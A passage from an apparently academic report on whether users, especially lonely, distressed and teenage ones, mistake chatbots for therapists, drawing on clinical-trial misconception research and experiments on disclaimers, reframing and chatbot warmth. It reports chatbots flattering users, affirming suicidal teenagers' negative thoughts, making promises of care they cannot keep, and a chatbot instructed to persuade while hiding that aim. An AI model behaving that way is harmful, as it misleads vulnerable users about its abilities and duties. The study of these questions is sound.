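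This is only indirect evidence about the care belief. The category combines therapists with teachers, who have very different duties, and each person was counted under one role, so we can't tell from the survey who saw a chatbot as both friend and therapist. Among the Character.AI users who were still active after a year, the researchers classed 42% as describing a supportive companion and only 7% as describing an adviser for reflection and support. Most people in that sample may never have thought of the chatbot as therapy.

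People who know that a chatbot is a machine may still lose sight of this while talking to it. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) draws on diaries, chat transcripts and interviews from 24 adults who used AI for emotional support at least weekly. Understanding the technology in more detail seemed to help these users trust it, but the chatbots' warm, personalised language seemed to discourage them from remembering that they were talking to a machine. The study excluded people taking medication for their mental health, so we can learn little from it about the most distressed users.

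### Is believing in a friend the same as believing in a therapist?

A lonely man who believes his companion chatbot is fond of him may be wrong, but he doesn't necessarily think it has a therapist's training or duties. Friends have neither, and the man may like the chatbot precisely because it doesn't treat him as a patient.

Sahandi and Banks describe a view on which he isn't making a mistake, because the bond is a real experience whatever the chatbot is. This seems right about the closeness he feels, since he can feel close to something without believing anything in particular about it. The view is less convincing if he also believes that the chatbot is committed to him, because its maker can change or withdraw it. Volpato and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users complained that their chatbots behaved unexpectedly after software updates. A man who expects his companion to stay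 the same out of loyalty has a false belief about friendship rather than therapy.

However, some beliefs about friends overlap with the care belief. People expect friends to keep their secrets and to get them help if they are in danger. A woman might believe that her companion chatbot loves her and so would ring her sister if she took an overdose. If the product can't contact anyone, her mistake could be as dangerous as thinking it was a therapist, even though she would sincerely agree that it isn't one.

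If loneliness works by making chatbots seem like friends, it should mainly affect whether people believe a chatbot will keep their conversations confidential and step in to help. It should have much less effect on whether they think a chatbot has a therapist's training or professional duties. This is a guess, because none of the loneliness studies described here measured these beliefs separately.

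Other lonely users hold none of these beliefs. They may know that nobody will come if they stop replying, but would still rather talk to a chatbot than spend the evening in silence.

### What would show that loneliness raises the care belief?

The most convincing finding would be that making people less lonely also makes them less likely to hold the care belief, without changing what else they know about the chatbot. Researchers could test this by offering a random half of a companion chatbot's users places in a weekly walking group, just as they could offer help with debts to test the role of distress. They would ask users separately about each part of the care belief, whether the chatbot has feelings for them, and neutral facts such as the chatbot's price.

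If the walking group only made people less likely to think the chatbot was fond of them, loneliness would affect beliefs about friendship but not about care. If it also changed their answers about confidentiality and emergencies, but not about training or duties, they had probably expected from the chatbot what they would expect from a friend. If all four parts of the care belief weakened, that would be good evidence that loneliness leads people to mistake chatbots for therapists.

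Researchers should measure the desire for company as well as loneliness, because the results for the two were so different in the Replika study. They could also start with a quicker experiment, asking a random half of current users to think about a close relationship, as Bartz and her colleagues did, before answering the same questions. With about 600 users, this would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share who hold the care belief. But thinking about a loved one for a few minutes may do little to change a belief held for months, so the walking-group experiment would still be worth running if the reminder made no difference.

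## Are teenagers more likely than adults to mistake a chatbot for a therapist?

It is unclear whether teenagers are more likely than adults to mistake a chatbot for a therapist. Young children understand clinical trials worse than adults, but teenagers in trials understand them about as well as their parents or only slightly worse. Younger teenagers ask chatbots for mental-health advice less often than young adults. In one experiment, most 11- to 15-year-olds preferred a chatbot that talked like a caring friend to a plainer one, and they trusted it more. But the researchers did not compare the children's trust with adults' or ask about a therapist's duties.

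### Teenagers and parents in clinical trials

In adult trials, older people tend to be more likely to hold the misconception, as in the 44-trial interviews and the Finnish survey of Parkinson's patients. This trend may not continue below 18, since the older participants often had less schooling, and a 13-year-old has had even less. Still, it doesn't support the idea that being young makes the misconception more likely. Casati, Ellul and colleagues (2022) state in *Paediatric biobanking for health* that children are particularly prone to the misconception, but they offer no data of their own and add that parents are vulnerable too.

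The largest comparison of teenagers with adults comes from a trial that tested an antidepressant, CBT, the two together and a placebo on 439 depressed adolescents aged 12 to 17. *Research knowledge among the participants in the Treatment for Adolescents With Depression* reports that 295 of the adolescents and 323 parents filled in a questionnaire six weeks after treatment began. Out of 12 questions about the trial, the adolescents got 10.3 right on average and the parents 11.2. More than 90% of those who answered knew the trial's main purpose, that they or their child might get a placebo, and that they could withdraw. A third of the adolescents did not return the questionnaire, and they may have understood less.

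About a third of those who answered called the trial "education" rather than "research", and in the CBT group 49% did. That answer is understandable, because CBT teaches skills and sets homework. But it suggests that people more easily forget they are in an experiment when their part is talking to someone. Conversations with chatbots could have a similar effect on people of any age.

Interviews with adolescents and parents in a British trial of three talking therapies for depression showed no clear difference in how well the two groups understood the study. Midgley, Isaacs and colleagues (2016), in *The experience of adolescents participating in a randomised clinical trial*, judged that 34 of 76 adolescents understood the study and 33 generally did not, so 51% of those they could classify understood it. One 16-year-old said, "I was just thinking I'm getting therapy, that's that." O'Keeffe,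 Weitkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Parents' understanding and motivation to take part in a randomized controlled trial*, judged that 17 of the 36 parents who discussed the matter (47%) understood the study. With so few people, the true gap could be around 20 percentage points in either direction.

Some parents made the original error about individual care. Of the 24 who discussed how the trial allocated treatment, 14 did not understand that allocation was random, and some thought the professionals would choose the right therapy for their child. But neither study set out to test understanding, and the interviews took place at least eight months after the families joined, so some people may have forgotten.

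Some of the teenagers' remarks sound like misconceptions but may not be. Five said they had joined to get help sooner, including a 17-year-old who had heard that ordinary therapy had a waiting list. If the list was long, she was right that the trial could get her help sooner.

The gap between children and adults seems wider at younger ages. In *because I am something special*, Koelch, Singer and colleagues (2009) interviewed 19 German children aged 7 to 15 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), whom doctors had asked to join drug trials, and 19 parents. Seventeen of the children precisely understood the possible side effects. But 13 did not understand that the main purpose was research, and almost all of them thought the purpose was to benefit them personally, as did more than a third of the parents. None of the children understood that they had an even chance of getting a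 placebo.

One 12-year-old expected to be "something like a guinea pig", which was roughly correct. But when the interviewer asked why the doctors had approached him, he said he was a special case because he was very intelligent and had several conditions at once. Like the woman in the 1982 interview, he understood the general idea but did not apply it to himself.

Older and healthier children did better when asked about an invented trial of an allergy drug. In *Consent to research participation*, Reetz, Richter and colleagues (2021) gave a consent form to 279 pupils at a German secondary school, with an average age of 13. About 95% identified the trial's purpose and 84% knew how it allocated the placebo. But 58% thought the drug would help them get better, and 49% agreed that clinical trials are done to improve the participants' health.

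The school study had no adult comparison, and Reetz and colleagues doubt that their question about personal benefit was precise enough. But adults don't obviously do better on such questions. Only 22% of the Finnish patients correctly rejected a similar statement about the aim of trials, compared with about 48% of the pupils. The wording differed and the pupils attended an academic school, so these figures don't show that 13-year-olds understand trials better than Finnish pensioners, but they do make it harder to attribute the pupils' mistakes to their age.

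Studies of childhood cancer found more confusion, again in both generations. For *The Experiences of Children Enrolled in Pediatric Oncology Research*, Unguru, Sill and Damani (2010) interviewed 37 patients aged 7 to 18. HealthDay (2010) reported that more than half did not know or remember that their treatment was part of research, and 19 of the 22 in a clinical trial said they had not understood the doctors' explanation when they agreed to join.

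Cousino, Zyzanski and colleagues (2012), in *Communicating and Understanding the Purpose of Pediatric Phase I Cancer Trials*, questioned 60 parents whose children could join an early safety trial. Only 32% substantially understood its scientific purpose, and 35% understood little or nothing. The researchers observed doctors explaining the trials to 85 families, and the doctors said that the trial was testing the drug's safety in only 23% of cases, which may partly explain the parents' poor understanding. Understanding also differed greatly by parents' social position, which the researchers judged from education and occupation. About 84% of those in the highest group had at least a partial understanding, compared with 33% in the lowest.

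Children's trouble with trials may therefore come largely from not knowing what research is. Waligora, Dranseika and Piasecki (2014), in *Child's assent in research*, review a study in which 24% of children aged 6 to 9 could define "research", compared with 72% of adults. But a smaller study in the same review, of 44 people aged 7 to 20, found no differences by age, and its adolescents and young adults understood abstract ideas no better than the children did. Midgley and colleagues cite a survey of 82 high-school students in Michigan, only a third of whom had heard of a clinical trial. Most teenagers have heard of chatbots, so they may not misunderstand them in the way they misunderstand trials.

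### Reasoning when calm and judgement under pressure

Teenagers might understand what a chatbot is when a researcher asks them, but lose sight of it when they are upset. Research on adolescent development gives some reason to expect this. The psychologist Laurence Steinberg and his colleagues tested more than 900 people aged 10 to 30 and found that cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning improved between 11 and 16 and then levelled off (Medical Xpress, 2009). Psychosocial maturity, which includes self-control and thinking about the future, took longer to develop. People aged 16 and 17 were less mature in this sense than those aged 22 and over, and people aged 18 to 21 were less mature than those aged 26 and over.

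A later study by Icenogle and colleagues found much the same in 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 from 11 countries. According to *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context*, the study found that people reason as well as adults by about 16, but that their impulse control and resistance to peer influence keep improving into their twenties.

A 16-year-old should therefore be able to understand a chatbot's privacy notice about as well as an adult when calm, though a 12-year-old may not. The effect of slow psychosocial development on the care belief is less clear, because self-control mainly affects what people do with what they know. A 16-year-old girl might type out a secret on impulse even though she knows a company will store it. Immaturity would then lead her to disclose more than she should without giving her a false belief about the chatbot.

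Strong feelings could also stop her from applying what she knows to her own case, which would be closer to the misconception. Neither study tested this. Steinberg's example was a 16-year-old who is with friends in a heated situation and usually has no time to talk to an adult first. Someone alone with a chatbot has time to ask an adult, but most young people who get mental-health advice from chatbots don't seem to do so.

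### How many young people ask chatbots for help

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental-health advice. RAND, which ran the survey, reports in *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) that the figure was 13.1% a year earlier. The question covered advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, so a boy who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam would be included. A similar share of young people, 19.8%, reported counselling from a mental-health professional.

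Use rose with age. After adjustment for sex, region and other characteristics, people aged 18 to 21 had 3.65 times the odds of having used a chatbot this way compared with those aged 12 to 14. If 8% of the younger group had done so, about 24% of the older group would have. The estimate is imprecise, and the odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 6.7, but even the low end is a substantial difference. The question covered any past use, so older respondents had also had more years to try it.

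Adults don't seem to use chatbots for mental health less than teenagers do. About 35% of the adults surveyed by Ueda and colleagues used AI for their mental health in a typical week, though the surveys of adults and teenagers aren't strictly comparable. So if few of the people who believe a chatbot is providing care turned out to be 13-year-olds, selection could be the reason.

Of the young people who had asked for advice, 91.7% called it somewhat or very helpful. RAND cautions that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users. If so, users misestimated how helpful the advice was. The survey did not ask which chatbots people had used or what they had talked about, according to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026), so nobody can check the ratings against the advice.

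Most users (63.3%) had told no one about their chatbot use. About 28% had told a friend, and 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Young people who keep quiet may be ashamed, or may think asking ChatGPT about a bad mood is as unremarkable as a web search. Either way, adults who don't know a young person is using the chatbot can't correct a mistaken belief about it. This isn't unique to young people, since most of the Belgian chatbot users who were in therapy hadn't told their therapist.

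Young people who had spoken to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot for advice, perhaps because they had more to ask about. This also means that many young users have had some contact with real care and can compare a chatbot with it.

### Trust in a chatbot that talks like a friend

The most direct evidence on how young teenagers see chatbots comes from *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), an experiment with 284 pairs of American parents and children. The children were aged 11 to 15, with an average age of 13. Of the children, 94% had used a general-purpose chatbot and 58% had used a companion app.

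Each child and each parent read two conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. Kim and colleagues generated both with GPT-4.5 and matched them closely for length (175 and 179 words). In both, the chatbot was supportive and encouraged the student to tell the group how they felt.

The two versions differed in style. In the relational version, the chatbot wrote as though it had feelings, and it made promises. It claimed to care, offered to listen "anytime", and ended with "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the transparent version, it said that AI doesn't experience feelings, avoided saying "I", and referred to what many students go through and what research has found.

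Among those who preferred one chatbot or liked both equally, 66.8% of the children and 53.4% of the parents preferred the relational chatbot, while 13.8% of the children and 28.8% of the parents preferred the transparent one. These percentages exclude 31 children and 19 parents who wanted neither chatbot or were unsure. When they are included, about 60% of the children and half of the parents chose the relational style, a gap of about ten percentage points.

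The parents' choice is also hard to interpret because the paper says in one place that they were choosing for their child and in another that they were choosing for themselves. A father might enjoy a warm chatbot himself but want a more guarded one for his daughter. In that case, the gap would be between what children like and what parents allow, and it wouldn't show that adults find warmth less appealing.

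The children also rated each chatbot on scales from 1 to 5:

| Children's rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike (anthropomorphism) | 4.03 | 3.30 | Yes |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | Yes |
| Can be trusted | 3.95 | 3.64 | Yes |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | Yes |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | No |

The effect on emotional closeness is the most convincing because it is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect on trust is less certain because it was the smallest difference in any rating, and Kim and colleagues don't list it among the results that held up when they also adjusted for earlier chatbot use and diagnoses.

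They conclude that the children found the two styles similarly helpful, but the figures don't really establish this. The gap in average helpfulness (0.41) was bigger than the gap in trust (0.31), though only the trust gap was significant in the adjusted analysis. The children may have found the warmer chatbot more helpful, which matters for designers who hope that a plainer style would reduce attachment without making the chatbot seem less helpful.

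Children who preferred the relational chatbot reported worse family relationships, more stress and more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. Their scores averaged 46.6 against 51.9 for family relationships, 55.8 against 51.6 for stress, and 51.3 against 44.9 for anxiety, on scales where 50 is the average for the reference population and 10 is one standard deviation. Their friendships were also worse than those of children who liked both chatbots equally, but not significantly worse than those of children who preferred the transparent one.

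These differences fit the idea that unhappy or isolated children are more drawn to a chatbot that seems to care. But there was no significant difference in depressive symptoms, and the difference in social isolation was borderline. Parents reported the depressive symptoms and may have missed some. The comparisons with the transparent style also rely on only about 35 children who chose it. And distressed children may prefer a chatbot that seems to care without being any more likely to mistake it for a therapist.

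Age made little difference. Younger children trusted the relational chatbot slightly more (r = −0.15), but age accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust. Age was unrelated to how humanlike they found either chatbot, although Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which younger adolescents anthropomorphized more. Sex mattered about as much as age, and boys rated the relational chatbot higher than girls did on all five scales. The participants' ages spanned only four years, so these results are limited evidence of how teenagers differ from adults.

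The parents rated both chatbots on the same scales, but Kim and colleagues did not analyse those ratings in this paper. If the parents also gave the relational chatbot about 4 out of 5 for trust, the children's score would look like an ordinary response to friendly writing. Until someone makes that comparison, there is good evidence that a warm style makes young teenagers feel closer to a chatbot, but this experiment provides no evidence that they trust it more than adults do.

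Trust in this sense is also fairly different from the care belief. The children rated their trust on a single item, from "I cannot trust" to "I can trust", for a chatbot that had given someone sensible advice on a school project. A child could reasonably give it a 4 and still know that it has no training and can't phone anyone. The promises in the relational version are closer to the care belief. A child who takes "I've got your back no matter what happens" literally might expect the chatbot to act if they were in danger, but the questionnaire had no item on that.

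### What teenagers believe a chatbot owes them

Much of the public concern about teenagers and chatbots stems from two deaths. Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide after long exchanges with a character on Character.AI, and Adam Raine, 16, after long exchanges with ChatGPT. Their families' lawsuits allege that the chatbots contributed to the deaths. Kim and colleagues describe the transcripts in such cases as intimate, humanlike and highly affirming, with the chatbot sometimes agreeing with the user's negative thoughts.

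That evidence shows what the chatbots wrote but doesn't establish what either boy believed. The companies could be at fault even if both boys knew exactly what they were talking to. The best evidence that a boy believed he was receiving care would be his own words, for example that he expected someone to read his messages and send help. A belief that a character loved him would not be enough.

To avoid mistaking a chatbot for a therapist, a person needs to know roughly what a chatbot is and what a therapist owes a client. Teenagers may understand chatbots well, since many of them use them, but they may know less than adults about a therapist's duties because they have had fewer years in which to meet a therapist. Not knowing those duties could make the mistake either less or more likely. A 14-year-old who doesn't know that therapists have a duty of confidentiality can't assume that a chatbot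 shares it, but may still expect a chatbot to keep secrets because it sounds kind.

Teenagers may also have a different idea of what confidentiality is for. In the British depression trial, one mother was angry that the researchers would not tell her what her 16-year-old son had said to them. Many teenagers want to keep secrets from a parent more than from anyone else, and a chatbot that never reports to parents lets them do that. They might know that the company stores every word and not care. Researchers surveying teenagers should therefore ask separately whether they think parents, the company's staff or a court could see the conversation.

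The evidence supports only a guess about whether teenagers are more likely than adults to mistake a chatbot for a therapist. The trial studies and the research on reasoning suggest that a 12-year-old is somewhat more likely than an adult to get a chatbot's duties wrong, and that a calm 16-year-old probably is not. It is unclear whether an upset 16-year-old does worse than an upset adult, which matters because people often turn to chatbots for help when they are upset.

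Researchers could test this by asking pairs of parents and children the same factual questions about a chatbot, half of the pairs after using it for a dull task such as a shopping list and half after talking to it about a recent argument. If feelings interfere more with teenagers' judgement, older teenagers should score as well as their parents after the dull task but worse after the personal one. If younger teenagers score worse than their parents after either task, they probably never knew the facts, and a clear explanation might be enough to help them.

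## Can the misconception be corrected, and does correction work for vulnerable users?

In one randomised trial, patients held the therapeutic misconception less strongly after watching a 12-minute explanation of why clinical trials are designed as they are. It is less clear what would correct the care belief about chatbots. Telling people they are talking to an AI seems to change little, because almost everyone knows it already. Explaining a chatbot's risks or making it less personal does change how people see it. But none of the chatbot experiments below measured the care belief, and they mostly studied general samples of adults, so they can't show whether correction works for distressed, lonely or teenage users.

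### Explaining why trials are designed as they are

Christopher and colleagues ran their trial in Massachusetts in 2015 and 2016. The 154 patients who completed it were in treatment for heart disease (30), cancer (30), depression (35), diabetes (33) or high blood pressure (26). Each patient considered an invented trial, modelled on real ones, for their own illness. People with diabetes, for example, heard about a trial comparing a new inhaled insulin with an approved one.

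Eighty patients watched an ordinary consent presentation. The other 74 watched a narrated slideshow about the reasons for a trial's rules, then the same presentation. It explained that researchers run a trial because they don't know which treatment is better, and that they assign treatments by chance so that neither they nor the patients can bias the comparison. They restrict doses and other medicines to keep the results valid, and they hide who is taking what so that expectations don't affect the results. The slideshow ended by saying that these rules are meant to improve the science, not the participants' care.

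Patients who saw the slideshow averaged 24.9 on the Therapeutic Misconception Scale, compared with 30.9 for the others. The paper's abstract gives 26.4 instead of 24.9, which would shrink the difference from 6 points to 4.5, less than the 5 points the team considered meaningful. The 24.9 figure is probably right, because it matches the paper's table and the difference reported in the results.

Education strongly affected scores, and better-educated patients scored lower in both groups. By chance, more of the slideshow group had degrees (43%, compared with 31% of the other group), which would have made the slideshow look more effective than it was. But the difference between the groups remained significant after the team adjusted for education, and there was no sign that the slideshow worked only for educated people.

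The slideshow didn't seem to discourage people from joining the trial. About 52% of those who saw it said they would join, compared with 56% of those who didn't, though a study of this size could have missed a drop of up to 20 percentage points. Patients willing to join were no more mistaken than those who weren't (scores of 27.9 and 27.8). If the same is true of chatbots, correcting the care belief might not drive many people away from them.

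Patients with different diseases were about equally mistaken and responded similarly to the slideshow. This is mildly encouraging for people with depression, but only 16 patients with depression saw the slideshow, so it could have worked considerably better or worse for them than for the others. Clinicians had also checked that these patients were suitable, and the trial excluded people with psychotic disorders.

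The trials were hypothetical, so the explanation could work less well for someone who is counting on a real trial to help them. The patients also answered the questions right after the presentations, so we don't know how long the effect lasted.

### How reframing differs from a warning

A warning gives people a fact that they can fit into their existing understanding. Reframing is meant to change that understanding first, by explaining what an activity is for.

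The trial doesn't prove that reframing caused the improvement. The slideshow group also had 12 more minutes of teaching and heard about some of the rules twice, either of which might have been enough. However, Christopher and colleagues cite a review that found other audio-visual consent materials had very little effect on understanding, which suggests that the slideshow's content mattered.

Patients also received the explanation before they had learned anything about the trial they were considering, so it may have prevented mistakes rather than corrected them. It could be much harder to change the mind of someone who has confided in a chatbot every night for a year. In a lecture that Psychiatric News reported, Appelbaum gave a practical reason to explain early. Research participants who discover the truth later get angry, and some have sued. A chatbot user might discover the mistake during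 a crisis, when it could do the most harm.

### What "I am an AI" can correct

A statement can correct a mistake only if someone is making it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no notice, a second saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions to argue for the policy and hide that it was trying to persuade.

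On a 100-point scale, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with a label saying that participants were talking to an AI. Almost everyone in the labelled group remembered seeing the label, so they hadn't overlooked it. But 98% to 99% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had been talking to an AI. Revealing the AI's instructions cut the rise to 6.3 points.

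The experiment suggests that notices work better when they give people new information, although it was about politics, and learning that a campaign is trying to manipulate you is more alarming than learning that a chatbot has no duty of confidentiality. Most users already know that ChatGPT is software, so a notice saying "I am an AI" gives them no new information. In the interviews about privacy, a third of users wrongly thought that health-privacy law covered their conversations, and such a notice does not correct that mistake.

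Knowing that a chatbot is artificial does not prevent attachment either, as users' accounts in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) also indicate. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that labels may even deepen trust, though the label in the British experiment had no appreciable effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot.

A minority of users may need to be told that a chatbot isn't human. Krook cites a study in which some people still took a chatbot for a human after it had been identified as a chatbot. Researchers quoted in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) think that reminders within a conversation could help, because some users don't know that chatbots aren't real. A short notice takes little effort to add and may be worth showing for these users, even if it does nothing for most people.

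### Could repeated reminders do harm?

Some laws now require companion chatbots to remind users repeatedly that they aren't talking to a human, in New York at least every three hours. The public-health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a 2026 opinion paper that these reminders could be useless or even harmful. They think people often confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and won't judge them, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. A reminder might therefore encourage them to confide more, and confiding tends to strengthen attachment.

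They also worry that someone who feels a chatbot is their only friend may feel lonelier each time a message says it isn't a person. They warn that in the most extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They point to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot, but this doesn't show that a reminder played any part.

The argument that reminders make users confide more is plausible but incomplete. It is unclear why a reminder would have this effect on users who already know that the chatbot isn't human, though it might if it brought the fact to mind just as they were deciding what to say. The evidence that people confide more in machines is also mixed. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* notes that people often fear judgement less when they talk to a machine, but that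 distrust of machines may outweigh this in health care.

By contrast, an opinion piece in Undark (2025) called for frequent reminders instead of one-time notices, with wording that tells users the system has clear limits. Neither side cites an experiment that gave lonely users repeated reminders for weeks and tracked their mood. Campos-Castillo does not want to abandon reminders and calls for research on their wording and timing (Higley, 2026, *How to signal chatbots aren't human*).

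The wording of a correction may matter a great deal. New York's reminder must say that the companion can't feel human emotion, which corrects a belief about friendship. A lonely woman could accept that and still think that her messages are confidential. Telling her that the company stores them would correct part of her belief about care without telling her that her friend is unreal. Telling her that nobody will come in an emergency might still hurt, so she should probably get that message before she needs help, along with the number of someone who will come.

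### Explaining what a chatbot can't do

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared the usual notice that AI can make mistakes with fuller explanations in a study of 500 American adults. One group saw only the notice. The others read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer to a health question. Some of these groups also read about the features of language models that cause the risks.

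All participants then watched the same five conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness, and rated their trust in chatbots for health information. Those who read the cards averaged 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only the notice. They trusted chatbots' competence and goodwill less, and were less willing to share personal information. These questions come closer than most to measuring the care belief, although a person can distrust a chatbot and still think it has a therapist's duties. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks, but explaining how the models work made no clear difference.

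The cards did not change how people felt about using chatbots for company. Whether or not they had read the cards, participants were more comfortable turning to a chatbot than to a web search when they wanted someone to talk to. This preference need not be a mistake, since a web search can't hold a conversation. But it suggests that warnings about bad medical answers have little effect on people who are looking for company.

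The cards also did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Many participants wrote that they should check important information, but few said how. Some also drew new false conclusions, including one who took an example about privacy to mean that the AI could retrieve a real person's medical records. Anyone writing an explanation for distressed users should test whether it introduces errors like this.

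Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, argue that developers should present chatbots as tools with clear limits. This is the proposal closest to reframing, but an experiment suggests it might not work as hoped. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed 470 American adults either no video or one of three short videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions.

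The companion video led people to credit the models with more thought and feeling, but people who saw the machine or tool video credited them with no less than people who saw no video. Ratings of emotional capacities had little room to fall, since they averaged under 2 out of 7 outside the companion group, but ratings of thinking had plenty. People who saw the tool video also trusted the models' answers more than those who saw the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31 out of 7). Someone who learns that a chatbot is "just a tool" may conclude that it is reliable.

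In a second study, of 604 people, the machine video did make viewers less likely to accept self-contradictory answers. Explanations can therefore make people more careful without changing what they think a chatbot is.

### A less personal style

Developers can also change how a chatbot talks instead of explaining to users what it is. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), a review of ways to make chatbots' language less human, includes a proposal to replace "I" with "language models", but the researchers who proposed it did not measure any of the perceptions or impacts that the review lists.

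 In other words, it is unknown whether that change affects what users believe.

The evidence on warmth in general is much better. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots that ranged from cold and formal to very friendly, all made by adjusting the activity inside a single language model. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

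People with the friendlier versions saw the chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool, by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. They were also sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points) and believed more strongly that AI really is conscious (by 5 points). But they did not find the chatbot more helpful, and their mental health was no better after a month. The friendlier versions lifted mood slightly after each conversation, but this benefit faded over time.

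A less personal style therefore seems to change beliefs with little harm to users. Kim and colleagues' comparison of two styles suggests that it also makes young teenagers feel less close to a chatbot. But a cold style can also upset people. When participants in the British study could choose to say goodbye at the end, about 16% felt worse after parting from the coldest version, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

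Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned some participants to discuss emotional topics and others to discuss politics. Those who discussed emotional topics saw the chatbot as more of a friend (by about 6 points) and felt more comfortable sharing personal information. The subject of a conversation therefore affects how people see a chatbot, but the researchers did not ask whether participants expected confidentiality or help in a crisis, as a patient would.

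### Does correction work for vulnerable users?

| Correction | Tested on distressed, lonely or young people? | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reframing of clinical trials (Christopher and colleagues) | Partly, as 35 of 154 patients had depression | Beliefs, but not willingness to join |
| AI label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | No, general adult sample | No meaningful change in opinions or warmth |
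| Cards about risks (Zhou and colleagues) | No, general adult sample | Trust and stated intentions; the study did not measure behaviour |
| Machine or tool video (Chen and colleagues) | No, general adult sample | Not beliefs about the models' minds; the machine video made people more careful |
| Less personal style (Kirk and colleagues) | No, general adult sample | Beliefs and attachment, and mood briefly |

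General samples include some distressed and lonely people, but a correction can work on average and still fail for them. Detecting this requires a large sample. If half the users in a study are distressed and an explanation works only half as well for them as for the rest, detecting that difference takes about nine times as many people as detecting that the explanation works on average.

Correction could work either worse or better for vulnerable users than for others. A user who is exhausted or panicking may not take in a series of cards. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people who disliked effortful thinking became less sure when to rely on a chatbot after reading the cards. But people who knew least about AI trusted chatbots most at first, and the cards lowered their trust the most. If some vulnerable users are mistaken because they lack information, they may have the most to gain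 from a good explanation.

### What a reframing for chatbots might say

A chatbot version of the slideshow would begin with the purpose of the service. For an invented general-purpose chatbot that stores conversations and can't contact anyone, it might say that a company built one program to answer almost any request, from recipes to break-ups, and that talking about your health does not turn it into a health service. Each limit would then follow from that purpose:

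- **Competence:** The program learned from a vast amount of writing, some of it about therapy, so it can sound like a therapist. It has no clinical licence, and no clinician checks its replies before you read them.
- **Duty:** A therapist takes you on as a client and must act in your interest. The company is selling you a product, so it has some legal duties to you, but not those.
- **Confidentiality:** The company keeps your messages in order to run the service. The rules that protect a therapist's notes generally don't apply to them, and a court may be able to demand them.
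- **Crisis response:** Nobody is following your conversation. The program can show you a helpline number, but it can't ring anyone or send help, so you would need to make the call yourself.

The details of the explanation would have to match the product. Jane's chatbot could alert her therapist, so telling her it couldn't would replace one false belief with another. Users should also see the explanation before their first personal conversation, when they are more likely to be calm, and a much shorter version should be available later.

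To test this explanation, researchers could give it to some new users, give others an ordinary disclaimer, and give a third group an equally long description of the chatbot's other features. The third group would show whether any benefit came from the explanation's content rather than the extra time. Researchers should ask about each part of the care belief immediately and again a month later, after a personal conversation. They should also record whether users sought human help when they needed it and whether lonely users felt worse.

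## Should safeguards be aimed at distressed and lonely users or at everyone?

Companies should aim crisis help at people in crisis, but they should tell everyone what a chatbot can and can't do. Even if distress makes people more likely to mistake a chatbot for a therapist, most of those who make the mistake may not be distressed, because most users aren't. Software can also recognise suicidal messages much more easily than loneliness, and searching conversations for either reduces users' privacy.

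### Vulnerable groups and layers of vulnerability

Research ethics has traditionally treated vulnerability as a feature of groups. Ethics committees give psychiatric inpatients extra protection, for example, on the assumption that illness and life in hospital make them less able to look after their own interests. The philosopher Florencia Luna proposed instead that vulnerability comes in layers. Each layer depends on a person's situation as well as their characteristics, so people can gain or lose layers, and members of the same group may have different ones.

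*Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* (Palk, Bitta and colleagues, 2020) explains how an ethics committee could use this idea. The committee would list the layers of vulnerability that study participants might have and work out what could trigger each one. Someone with a psychiatric disorder, for instance, might come to harm where people stigmatise mental illness, but not where they accept it. The committee would then deal first with the layers most likely to cause serious harm, especially "cascade layers", which create or worsen others. For example, a student with an undiagnosed disorder might fail her course, become more ill as a result and then lose her friends.

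The team's main example is genetic research that admits psychiatric outpatients but excludes inpatients. People's ability to make decisions varies so much that some outpatients may understand a study less well than some inpatients. Those inpatients may be more stable because they are taking their medication and have somewhere to live. A committee that has approved a test of capacity to consent also has little reason to stop inpatients from taking it.

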